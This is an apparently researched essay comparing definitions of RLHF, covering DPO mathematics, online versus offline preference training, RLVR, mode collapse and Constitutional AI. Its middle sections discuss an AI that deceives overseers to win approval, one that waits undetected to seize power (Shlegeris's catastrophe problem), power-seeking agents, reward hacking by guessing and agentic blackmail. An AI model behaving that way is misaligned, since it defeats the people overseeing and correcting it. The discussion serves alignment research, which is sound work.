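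Experiments also have to define what counts as unaided. When Leike's team tested whether its critic helped people judge code, participants could not run the code or write tests for it, with or without the critic. Programmers normally do both. Such an experiment may underestimate how well people would do without a critic if they had ordinary software.

### Whether anyone still relies on unaided ratings

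Another objection is that the narrow verdict may be true of a method that hardly anyone now uses alone. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, described how the company has an AI agent try to provoke a model into misbehaving and another AI judge the result. To stop models from taking harmful actions such as blackmail when working as agents, the company used example answers, extra reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for reward modelling, after which such actions fell to almost zero in its tests. Few of these steps resemble a contractor choosing between two answers.

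People who define RLHF as rating by unaided humans can reply that they predicted this shift toward AI assistance. In its 2022 plan, OpenAI called for such assistance because it expected people to become unable to judge the work alone. This doesn't show that every developer changed course for that reason, since AI labels are also cheaper and faster.

A better reply is that unaided human judgement still matters when people no longer supply most of the ratings. Leike writes that current methods work partly because people can still read and understand what the models produce. People rely on that understanding to make synthetic data, read transcripts and measure progress. He expects that many of these methods will no longer work the same way once people can't follow the models' actions, and he calls this problem unsolved. If he is right, the weakness he saw in RLHF in 2022 also affects the methods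 that have partly replaced it. But he also reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, now does most of the transcript reading, so even this reliance on people is shrinking.

### Leike's two uses of the term

Leike does not always use RLHF in the narrow sense. In the February 2023 talk, he described his theme as "scaling RL from human feedback", and about a minute later pointed to the stage at which he expected RLHF to start failing. The rest of the talk is about using AI to help people evaluate AI, with plain RLHF as the first level. The 2022 plan similarly describes RLHF as limited but also as a "core building block" of the proposals that OpenAI found most exciting. On AXRP, he called scalable oversight a "natural continuation" of RLHF.

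These statements are compatible. Someone who tries to scale a method presumably thinks it does not scale yet, and a building block can be necessary without being enough. On this reading, Leike uses "RLHF" to mean the existing procedure and "scaling RLHF" to mean adding what it lacks.

But a "continuation" of RLHF could be either an improved form of it or a successor to it, and the result of Casper and colleagues' test depends on which. Leike did not need to choose, because he was making the practical claim that developers will need new techniques to supervise work that people cannot judge, and that collecting more ratings of the current kind will not be enough.

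## The view that RLHF means a reward model trained on human judgements

Under the pipeline definition, RLHF is any method that collects human feedback, fits a reward model to it and optimises a policy against that model. A rater who consults an AI assistant before choosing still gives human feedback, so assisted rating seems to count as RLHF here, though not under the unaided-rater definition. But some methods that rely entirely on human judgement do not count.

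### How strict the definition is

Casper and colleagues require all three processes, so they would count training on people's written comments as RLHF as long as a reward model learns from the comments. In 2023, they knew of nobody who had applied such techniques to large language models.

One remedy they list for faulty reward models is to have people supply the rewards directly in some safety-critical situations. This would take more human judgement than ordinary RLHF, but it would not count as RLHF under a definition that requires fitting a reward model.

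Their wording is also slightly ambiguous about the last process, optimising the policy. The short definition covers any way of optimising the policy for outputs the reward model favours, while the step-by-step account specifies reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling, in which the policy imitates the answers that a reward model scored highest, therefore fits only the short definition.

Kaufmann and colleagues set four criteria for the work their survey covers:

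- Developers learn a reward model from human feedback and use it to train the policy.
- Human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. This rules out methods in which people merely supplement a goal that somebody has already specified.
- People give feedback interactively during training, which rules out learning purely from demonstrations.
- The system can keep training without waiting for feedback, and nobody has to be present all the time.

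These criteria are in some ways stricter than the three processes. If a developer collects every comparison before training starts, they carry out all three processes but seem to fail the requirement of interactive feedback. The second criterion also seems to exclude AI feedback, at least where an AI model's judgement determines which output is better.

However, Kaufmann and colleagues are only choosing what to survey, and they don't claim that the work they leave out isn't RLHF. They describe RLHF more broadly as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. They even write of "performing RLHF without reward learning", which they say was rare for a long time, until interest revived with language models. So of the two surveys, only the one by Casper and colleagues requires a method to use a reward model to count as RLHF.

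### Tracing a defect to a part

The pipeline definition is attractive mainly because it helps to locate faults. Casper and colleagues sort their 23 problems by the part of the pipeline where they arise. The robotic hand that moved into people's line of sight, for example, did so because of a problem with the feedback, and a better reinforcement learning algorithm would only have taught it the same behaviour faster.

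Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can also evaluate a separate reward model in isolation and train it with ordinary supervised learning. Casper and colleagues are less optimistic about evaluation, because people mostly use reward models where nobody knows the true reward. They therefore usually check a reward model by training a policy on it and seeing how the policy behaves, and a bad result could come from either the reward model or the policy.

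Casper and colleagues also organise their proposals for public disclosure by component. Companies would report how they selected raters, how the reward model's loss function treats disagreement between them, and how the trained policy held up under deliberate attack. A company that trained without a reward model would have nothing to report in the reward model section, though its raters might disagree just as much.

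### Direct preference optimisation

The most popular method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from the same objective as standard RLHF, which is a reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

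The first step is to find the best possible policy for a given reward $r$. For one prompt $x$, define

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum runs over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. Let $\rho_\pi(x,y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under a policy $\pi$, divided by its probability under the starting model. For this prompt, the objective then becomes

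$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\rho_\pi(x,y)\big] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

This formula is hard to use directly, because nobody can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve it for the reward:

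$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{C}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\phi}(x,y_w) - \beta\log\rho_{\pi_\phi}(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

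This is the reward model's loss from standard RLHF, with $\beta\log\rho_{\pi_\phi}$ in place of the score. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the substitution can still represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could express. In experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than RLHF with PPO, and did as well or better on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

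Whether DPO lacks a reward model depends partly on what the term means. The DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and Lambert writes that people often overlook this and think of DPO as training only a policy. But the reward is calculated from the policy's own probabilities. Developers never fit it separately, and the policy never produces new answers for it to score. DPO therefore seems to fall outside the pipeline definition. Casper and colleagues list it among the supervised methods that can complement or replace reinforcement learning.

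Yet DPO also learns any errors in the comparisons. In the earlier example, raters overlooked B's merits so often that A won 60% of the comparisons. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied reward gap equals $\ln 1.5$, the same gap that the reward model learned. A policy trained with DPO therefore also chooses A about 98% of the time.

Variants of DPO can reduce some of these faults. Lambert describes two, though neither can identify which raters missed something. One assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong. The other requires a minimum gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers, so that pairs need not all count equally.

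If RLHF means using a reward model trained on human judgements, a developer could follow the advice to avoid fundamental limitations by not using RLHF and simply switch to DPO. The developer would still have raters who cannot judge hard tasks, people whom a model can mislead, and a single ranking to represent a diverse society. Switching would avoid the instability of reinforcement learning, but Casper and colleagues class that problem as tractable.

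### What still separates DPO from online training

If DPO reaches the same optimum, it is puzzling that many developers still train a reward model and run reinforcement learning. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward model can represent exactly the same preferences as the policy. This holds for any number of comparisons, whatever answers they cover. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, so training one seems unnecessary.

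In practice the detour often helps. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training began, while in online DPO the current model wrote new ones at every step. They compared both with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores each relative to the group's average. A program checked the maths answers, and the same reward model labelled the chat answers in every run.

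| Training | Accuracy on Math500 problems | AlpacaEval win rate (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, answers from a model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of the gap disappears when the policy learns from its own fairly recent answers, even with the DPO loss. This suggests that using recent answers matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning. Lambert, reviewing several comparisons, puts DPO only "a hair behind" reinforcement learning, a much smaller gap than in the chat results here. The size of the gap probably depends a good deal on the data and the benchmark.

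There are several explanations for why old answers hurt training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the fixed dataset, which developers use because human feedback is slow and expensive. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those in the dataset, and comparisons between the old answers may provide little information about the new ones.

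*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a small example in which this goes badly wrong. Suppose people compared two answers and always preferred the first. Driving the second answer's probability to zero brings the DPO loss to its lowest possible value. As long as the first answer keeps some of the remaining probability, any amount of the rest can go to a third answer that nobody compared, even one that the starting model would never give. The standard objective rules out answers that the starting model would never give, because giving them any probability makes its drift penalty infinite. The DPO loss is calculated only from the answers in the dataset, so it does not penalize the third answer.

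A milder effect can occur in ordinary training. Lambert describes how DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, but lowers the rejected one more. The lost probability moves to other outputs, which may include behaviour absent from the data. How much this matters in practice is not well known.

Swamy and colleagues favour a different explanation, that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn the simple rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that do well by a simple rule. In their summarisation experiments, they used DPO as the optimiser for both the offline and the online runs, to separate the effect of fresh answers from that of the algorithm. They found evidence against several popular explanations, including the idea that online training does better only because it stays closer to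 the starting model. Their preferred explanation held up best, though they say they cannot conclusively rule out the other factors.

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) find that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on what the reward model and the policy are unable to represent. They also construct a case in which only a few features matter to the true reward, and RLHF needs significantly fewer comparisons than DPO to recover it. This fits the view that a separate reward model can be useful in itself.

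*Ultra-DPO* (2026) shows that the objective of online DPO becomes that of RLHF as the policy samples more of its possible answers. But when a reward model labels those answers, online DPO also inherits that model's bias, including its errors on unfamiliar answers.

Online DPO of this kind also fits the short version of the pipeline definition if people supplied the comparisons used to train the reward model. It then includes all three processes: collecting human feedback, training a reward model and training a policy to score well on it. Offline DPO on human comparisons has the same loss function but does not fit the definition. The definition's boundary matches a real difference in performance here, though perhaps partly by accident. If people labelled each batch of fresh answers themselves, there would be no reward model, so the method would not count as RLHF under this definition, but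 the policy would presumably still benefit from the fresh answers.

### A defect blamed on the wrong method

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published a LessWrong post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Mode collapse is a drastic loss of variety in a model's outputs. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original model, davinci, spread its guesses fairly evenly, choosing 42 slightly more often. The newer model chose 97 far more often than other numbers. When asked whether bugs are real, it kept replying that there was no one answer. If janus altered the middle of that reply, the model usually adapted for a sentence or so, then returned to nearly the same ending.

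Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, did not restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense. So the training had done something more complicated than make the model slightly more confident in everything it wrote.

Janus's post was originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Janus later added a correction after learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected. A separate post, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explained that OpenAI trained the model with the same human feedback data used in the InstructGPT paper but by a slightly different method, which was apparently "not technically RLHF".

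OpenAI's index of its models then clarified that text-davinci-002 was trained by supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model answers that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, which refers readers to the index, contrasts text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, which it describes as a "true" RLHF model trained with PPO against a reward model. The confusion was understandable because OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for both its RLHF research models and the models it sold.

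Whether the original title was wrong depends on the definition of RLHF. People had rated the answers, and OpenAI had trained the model on the best ones. Someone who uses RLHF for any training on unaided human ratings could reasonably include this method. Some LessWrong readers even counted it as reinforcement learning, because the model produces answers, receives ratings and learns to imitate the top-rated answers. Others objected that nothing in this training would make the model better than those answers typically are.

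The pipeline definition is more useful here because the correction changes what could explain why text-davinci-002 produced 97 so often. OpenAI had not trained the model against a reward model, so neither a reward model nor PPO could have directly caused this. They could still have caused it indirectly, since earlier RLHF models may have written some of the highly rated answers that text-davinci-002 learned to imitate.

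A later LessWrong post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003 and did not find the preference for 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the untuned model did not consistently give the most varied answers. The post also revisited a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, which text-davinci-002 had repeatedly ended with the lawyer walking out. The original davinci, at a low temperature, ended six of ten attempts with someone leaving. The proposed explanation is that the drift penalty in RLHF keeps a model close to its starting point, while ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

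These tests are too narrow to rule out that RLHF reduces variety. They mostly measure the variety of the next token, and a model can vary its wording while always telling the same story. One commenter recalled an RLHF model whose stories all ended in a wedding party, and found text-davinci-003 far harder than its predecessor to steer away from one kind of poem. The post acknowledges that GPT-4's probabilities became less reliable after RLHF. Its author told commenters that the original findings were not wrong, and that an attempt to measure similarity of meaning had failed.

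Other evidence does implicate RLHF. Janus cites a summarising model that researchers overtrained against its reward model, until it summarised almost every post using a single template that included misspellings. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which reinforcement learning reduced the variety of a model's outputs. In their explanation, reinforcement learning pushes a model to give the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, whereas pretraining teaches it to match how often each answer occurs. They add that this can be desirable. An assistant that is 90% sure that the answer is yes should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth.

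The derivation above suggests that some of this narrowing does not come from reinforcement learning itself. In the example with A and B, a 60–40 split among the comparisons became a 98–2 split with either method because $\beta$ was only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy would choose A 60% of the time, matching the comparisons. Loss of variety can therefore come from the objective that RLHF and DPO share, from optimizing a policy too far against a reward model, or from imitating a narrow set of good answers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, uses the term for loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction-tuning, which seems sensible because the causes are hard to tell apart from outside.

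### Replacing the human judge with a checker

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same optimiser as RLHF but has no human judge. Developers use it for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. Lambert places RLHF within preference fine-tuning and treats RLVR as a separate kind of post-training. RLVR is also not RLHF under the pipeline definition, since nobody collects judgements of the outputs or fits a reward model to them.

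*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and the reward depends only on the answer, for instance on whether it matches a reference. In the maths runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, a program called Math-Verify compared the answers, treating 2/4 and 0.5 as equal. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so under GRPO each correct solution gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

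A program checks the answers, so no contractor has to follow the reasoning and the limits of human judgement matter much less. They still matter somewhat, because people have to supply correct reference answers and choose suitable problems. Lanchantin and colleagues removed proofs, which are difficult to check by matching answers, and multiple-choice questions, on which a model can earn the reward by guessing. Earning the reward with a lucky guess is a small example of reward hacking.

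The limitations that Casper and colleagues trace to the policy carry over more directly. A policy can fail in use even after learning from perfectly correct rewards, and their argument that optimal agents tend to seek power does not depend on where the reward comes from. The component view works well here because replacing the source of the reward does not fix the optimiser's problems.

It is less clear what to call the training when the check does more than mark answers right or wrong. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes the same cycle of sampling answers, scoring them and updating the model, with a grader that each developer defines. The grader can measure accuracy, style or safety. A fixed rule could check some of that, but much of it takes judgement, and a grader that makes those judgements does the job of a rater or a reward model.

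Developers can also combine the two methods. Lanchantin and colleagues put maths problems and chat requests in the same batch, scoring the maths with the verifier and the chat with a reward model. Training on both rewards gave better average results across the two kinds of task than training on either alone. If the reward model was trained on human judgements, then under the pipeline definition this run is RLHF for the chat requests but not for the maths, although both rewards update the same policy. If that policy developed an unwanted behaviour, a developer might have to repeat the training with one reward removed to find out whether RLHF caused it.

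## The view that RLHF means training on any overseer's evaluations

Under the overseer definition, RLHF is fine-tuning a model on any overseer's evaluations of its outputs. The overseer can be a person working alone, a person with an AI assistant, or an AI model. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, stated this view most clearly in a December 2022 post that separates RLHF "broadly construed" from RLHF with unaided humans. He used the name this broadly because other people already seemed to, whether or not the overseer had help. He wondered whether this was unreasonable, and said he did not really care about the terminology.

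Usage is mixed. Lambert says AI feedback plays a role "within the RLHF process", mainly in producing preference data for the reward model, but he also introduces RLAIF as an alternative approach. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, wrote in 2023 about techniques for overcoming the fundamental difficulties with RLHF, which makes them sound like successors to RLHF. But in the same piece he listed feedback that combines human and AI work among the straightforward ways to improve RLHF.

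### Shlegeris's questions and answers

Shlegeris thought that people who called RLHF "a promising alignment strategy" and people who said it "won't work" were often answering different questions, so he addressed each question separately.

He first considered building a very powerful AI using feedback from unaided humans. He thought a developer would do this if they were hardly trying, and that it was pretty likely, though not certain, to go badly. He thought it might be even worse to train only on automated rewards, such as a curriculum of maths problems, and hope for the best. He doubted that many alignment researchers seriously proposed relying on unaided humans, since many who worked on RLHF shared his concerns about it.

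His answer about the broad sense was much more favourable. The best strategies he knew of fine-tune a model on feedback from people assisted by AI and software. Some of the inputs come from a red team, a group that looks for situations where the model behaves very badly. But he hesitated to call RLHF an alignment plan even in this sense. He compared it to backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates how to adjust each parameter of a neural network. A good alignment plan will probably use backpropagation, but developers who don't care about safety will use it too.

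The comparison to backpropagation is a little generous to RLHF, because backpropagation works the same way whatever goal a developer chooses, while fine-tuning on evaluations always rewards looking good to the overseer. Shlegeris agreed that the whole broad class of plans selects for models that look aligned, which makes a failure hard to detect, but he knew of no compelling alternative.

His views on research also depended on the sense of the term, so someone could accurately quote him as supporting or opposing "RLHF research". He normally advised against working on or funding improvements to RLHF itself, such as making it need fewer labels, partly because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He thought it plausible that RLHF had already done so to a notable degree. But he called research on schemes that use RLHF as a building block promising, and expected much of the best alignment work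 to be of that kind.

### Oversight problems and catastrophe problems

Shlegeris divided the dangers of the unaided plan into oversight problems, which are faults in the feedback, and catastrophe problems, which would remain even if the feedback were perfect.

An overseer's feedback cannot favour good outputs if the overseer doesn't know which outputs are good, and it favours deception if the overseer is wrong about them. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why being wrong is worse. If raters cannot tell A from B and choose at random, each wins half the comparisons, so the gap in scores is $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$ and training doesn't change the policy's choice between them. If raters wrongly prefer A, training magnifies their mistake, as in the earlier example.

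Shlegeris's example of a catastrophe problem is a model that lies in wait until it has a chance to grab power. Suppose that an honest policy $\pi_h$ and a waiting policy $\pi_w$ give the same answers, with the same probabilities, to every prompt in the training collection $\mathcal{D}$. Then for every possible reward $r$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_h}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_w}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

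A better overseer changes $r$, but no choice of $r$ tells the two policies apart. The drift penalty doesn't help either, because it also depends only on answers to training prompts. A red team changes $\mathcal{D}$ instead, and succeeds if it finds a prompt on which the waiting policy gives itself away. (None of this shows that training would produce a waiting policy, only that the reward would not correct one.)

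The commenter JanB found this common way of presenting RLHF's problems confusing. JanB argued that the oversight problems are specific to RLHF and that scalable oversight tries to address them. But the catastrophe problem can appear in any reinforcement learning that rewards or penalises only a model's outputs, including many scalable oversight schemes. JanB therefore asked why RLHF should be more likely to lead to an existential catastrophe than, say, recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate a model with the help of other models trained in a similar way. JanB also thought that people very rarely explain why oversight problems would cause a catastrophe.

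One possible answer is that the problems are connected. Overseers who mistakenly reward deception may make it more likely that a model will lie in wait. But this answer would need evidence that rewarding small deceptions during training leads to large ones later, and Shlegeris did not offer any.

JanB was clearly using the narrow sense of RLHF. Under the overseer definition, recursive reward modelling is a form of RLHF, so the oversight problems are tractable if that scheme, or any other the definition covers, overcomes them. Widening the definition helps much less with the catastrophe problem, because a new overseer still judges only outputs. Of the ten limitations that Casper and colleagues call fundamental, the schemes it adds could remove people's difficulty in judging hard tasks and the ease of misleading them. They are less likely to remove the policy's tendency to seek power, or its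 failures in use even when the rewards in training were correct. Red-teaming, which is part of Shlegeris's favoured plan, might reduce those problems, but it would have to find the dangerous inputs before the model received them in use.

### The motte-and-bailey worry

When davidad worried that careful answers to the easy questions would make readers too confident about building-block schemes, Shlegeris replied that he had not intended "this kind of motte and bailey".

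The phrase "motte and bailey" comes from a type of medieval castle in which people lived in an open courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a fortified mound (the motte) when attacked. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim someone wants to make, and the motte is a safer claim they defend when challenged. Here the motte would be that any workable plan will probably involve fine-tuning a model on somebody's evaluations. The bailey might be that recursive oversight deserves a large share of alignment research or, more worryingly, that the RLHF in current use is on its way to being safe.

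This can happen without dishonesty, since a reader may accept a claim about the broad method and later apply it to a company that uses only contractors. Shlegeris had good reason to separate these questions, since people conflate them, but separating them doesn't fully answer davidad, who also complained that an argument was missing. Shlegeris gave his opinion of building-block research in one sentence and didn't directly justify it.

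A second complaint was that the post shifted its subject. Shlegeris said that he knew of no compelling alternative, explaining that "training a model based on a reward signal" is basically all of machine learning. But davidad pointed out that the real concern was about human feedback, the question was about overseer feedback, and this answer was about any reward signal. Shlegeris admitted that he had conflated the last two. He didn't think this affected the situation much, but agreed that it was reasonable to ask him to justify that view. The distinction matters to his own argument, because he had said that automated rewards might be worse than unaided humans.

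davidad wanted some separation between a model's training target and people's judgement of whether the result looks good. Financial modellers do something similar when they hold back part of the historical data for testing. Robert Kirk, another commenter, replied that this was not yet an alternative. If the idea was to give human overseers AI assistance, Kirk saw no real difference from what Shlegeris was already proposing.

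In response, davidad suggested training a policy to achieve formally specified goals inside a simulation of the real world. If people disliked the results, they would write better goals, and training would not push the policy to mislead them. Kirk doubted that anyone could write such goals for most of what people care about. Choosing goals by their results would also still put some pressure on the system to produce results that look good, though less than RLHF does.

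If Kirk is right that AI-assisted rating is already RLHF, critics who want to replace RLHF need a method that differs from it much more than AI-assisted rating does. "Stop using RLHF" then becomes far more drastic advice than it is under the narrow definition.

### Methods outside the broad definition

RogerDearnaley proposed an alternative closer to RLHF, which applies the reward signal to the pretraining text, or to samples written by people or a weaker model, instead of to the outputs of the model in training. A very capable model would then have no opportunity to persuade its evaluators. Developers would probably need more feedback, because it would be less concentrated on what the model tends to write. This method uses an overseer but falls outside the overseer definition, because the overseer doesn't evaluate the model's outputs.

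In filtering, the model produces many answers and the developer keeps the one that scores best, without changing the model. An answer that fools an overseer will also fool them during filtering, so filtering does not remove oversight problems, but davidad argued that it makes them less damaging. People tend to prefer an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, writing that looks well-reasoned is somewhat more likely to be coherent and accurate. Filtering preserves that link, while reinforcement learning can break it by training the model to look well-reasoned whether or not it is coherent and accurate.

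Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, illustrated this with a model that has three skills. Skill A tries to make answers both true and persuasive, B only true, and C only persuasive. The answer's truth $T$ and persuasiveness $P$ are

$$T = \alpha a + \beta b, \qquad P = \alpha a + \gamma c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are normally distributed contributions from the three skills, and the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ add up to 1. The overseer can measure only $P$. To put invented numbers on it, let each weight start at one third, let $a$ and $b$ average 1 and $c$ average 2, and give each a standard deviation of 1.

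| Method | Persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 on average | 0.67 |
| Filtering for answers that score 2 | 2 | 1.17 |
| Reinforcement learning on the weights | 2 on average | 0 |

Reinforcement learning puts all the weight on C, the easiest source of persuasion. Filtering selects answers that happened to be persuasive, many of them because $a$ was high, which also makes them truer, but only about one answer in 60 reaches a score of 2.

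This result depends on the model's limits. Christiano commented that no change to the weights of the model in the example could make it both more truthful and more persuasive. Shlegeris pointed out that reinforcement learning with a drift penalty should, at its optimum, only raise the probability of answers the overseer likes, and he saw no general reason for that to be worse than filtering. Erik Jenner added that strong enough filtering can also break the link. Shlegeris also cited an experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which scores on an imperfect reward model had much the same relationship to scores on a more trusted one under both methods. Marks himself gave the example little weight. The evidence therefore doesn't show that replacing RLHF with filtering would make a model safer.

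Shlegeris even thought that RLHF was reasonably likely to be safer than prompt engineering, the careful wording of requests to a model, because it gets more out of the same model. In davidad's reconstruction of the argument, a successful power grab requires a higher level of performance than a useful job does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the job requires a performance of 60 and the power grab requires an underlying ability of 100. If RLHF draws out 80% of a model's ability, a model with an ability of 75 can do the job. If prompting draws out only 50%, the developer needs a model with an ability of 120, which is already dangerous. The argument is valid, but davidad was sceptical of several premises, including the assumption that a power grab requires more ability than the useful work does.

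### Critics who widen the term

Critics have reasons to use a wide term too. In their preprint, Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues called RLxF, their joint label for human and AI feedback, "woefully insufficient" for AI safety and ethical AI. A developer could not escape this criticism by replacing contractors with an AI judge. In the journal version, they dropped the label, softened the verdict to "deeply insufficient" and in places applied a criticism to only one kind of feedback. For example, they warned in the preprint that RLxF might reduce hate speech in Western contexts but fall short in places with fewer resources, and in the journal version they gave a similar warning about RLAIF.

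Ji and colleagues' survey *AI Alignment* (2023) uses the same label, RLxF, for the opposite purpose. It introduces RLxF as a framework for scalable oversight, in which the $x$ stands for a blend of AI and humans, and presents it as a way to extend RLHF to tasks that people cannot judge well alone. The survey's RLxF is also narrower than Shlegeris's broad RLHF. It puts debate and recursive reward modelling on separate branches of scalable oversight, although both can train a model on an overseer's evaluations.

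Other writers have grouped the methods for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which examines whether safety methods fail independently or together, puts human and AI feedback under the heading "Learning from Feedback". *Beyond human data*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, proposed renaming RLAIF "reinforcement learning from computational feedback", partly to make clear that the method isn't limited to language. That name would cover training on any computed measure of success.

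| Name | Source of the evaluations | Purpose of the wide name |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF "broadly construed" (Shlegeris) | Any overseer, with or without help | To separate a general technique from the unaided plan |
| RLxF (Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues) | People or AI | To criticise both together |
| RLxF (Ji and colleagues) | People, AI or both | To extend oversight to harder tasks |
| Reinforcement learning from computational feedback (Interconnects) | Any computed measure | To encourage wider use of RLAIF |

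If RLHF includes training on any overseer's evaluations, a critic who calls a limitation fundamental needs an argument that covers every such method, while a defender needs only one method that overcomes the limitation. Both are tempted to argue from a convenient example. The defender may cite a promising debate scheme that the company in question doesn't use, and the critic may conclude from faults in crowdworkers' ratings that AI feedback fails too.

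Some of the arguments that Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make do apply to every method that trains on an overseer's evaluations. They argue that values differ between communities and change over time, and that no training data can represent every situation in which those values matter. Replacing the overseer doesn't change that, and neither does abandoning RLHF, because they draw the same conclusion about any purely technical approach to aligning AI with human values.

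Their argument about raters' incentives applies less easily to AI judges. They suggest that data workers tend to give the ratings they expect their mostly Western employers to want. An AI judge has no employer to please. It may have learned a similar bias from its training text, but that claim would need separate evidence.

They also object that Constitutional AI has a judge choose the less harmful of two answers, so it may reward an answer that is still harmful. This objection applies to any judge, human or AI, who compares answers, but not to one who can give both a low score. The limitation is therefore tractable under the overseer definition.

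One practical reason to define RLHF broadly doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite reporting that underpaid crowdworkers may have an incentive to hand their rating work to language models. A developer who buys "human feedback" may therefore be training partly on AI judgements without knowing it. That developer would be using RLHF under the overseer definition, but might be wrong to say so under the other two.

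## When an AI model supplies the feedback

Developers who use AI feedback (RLAIF) openly give rating work to an AI model, whereas crowdworkers who do so presumably don't disclose it. The term comes from *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking people to label any answers for harm. Instead, they wrote a constitution, a short list of principles in ordinary language.

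### Constitutional AI step by step

Bai and colleagues began with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, so it often helped with harmful requests too. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the same model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it replies that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they prompt it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against the idea.

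In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback," a model critiqued and revised its answer to each of 182,831 prompts four times, using one of 16 principles drawn at random each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with some ordinary helpful answers. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised about as well without them. The researchers still kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

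The next stage replaces the human rater. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model gets a multiple-choice question about which answer better fits a given principle. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to options A and B and rescale them to add up to 1. If $p$ is the result for A, and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss on this pair is

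$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A human click amounts to a $p$ of 0 or 1. An AI label can be 0.75, which calls for a gap of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$.
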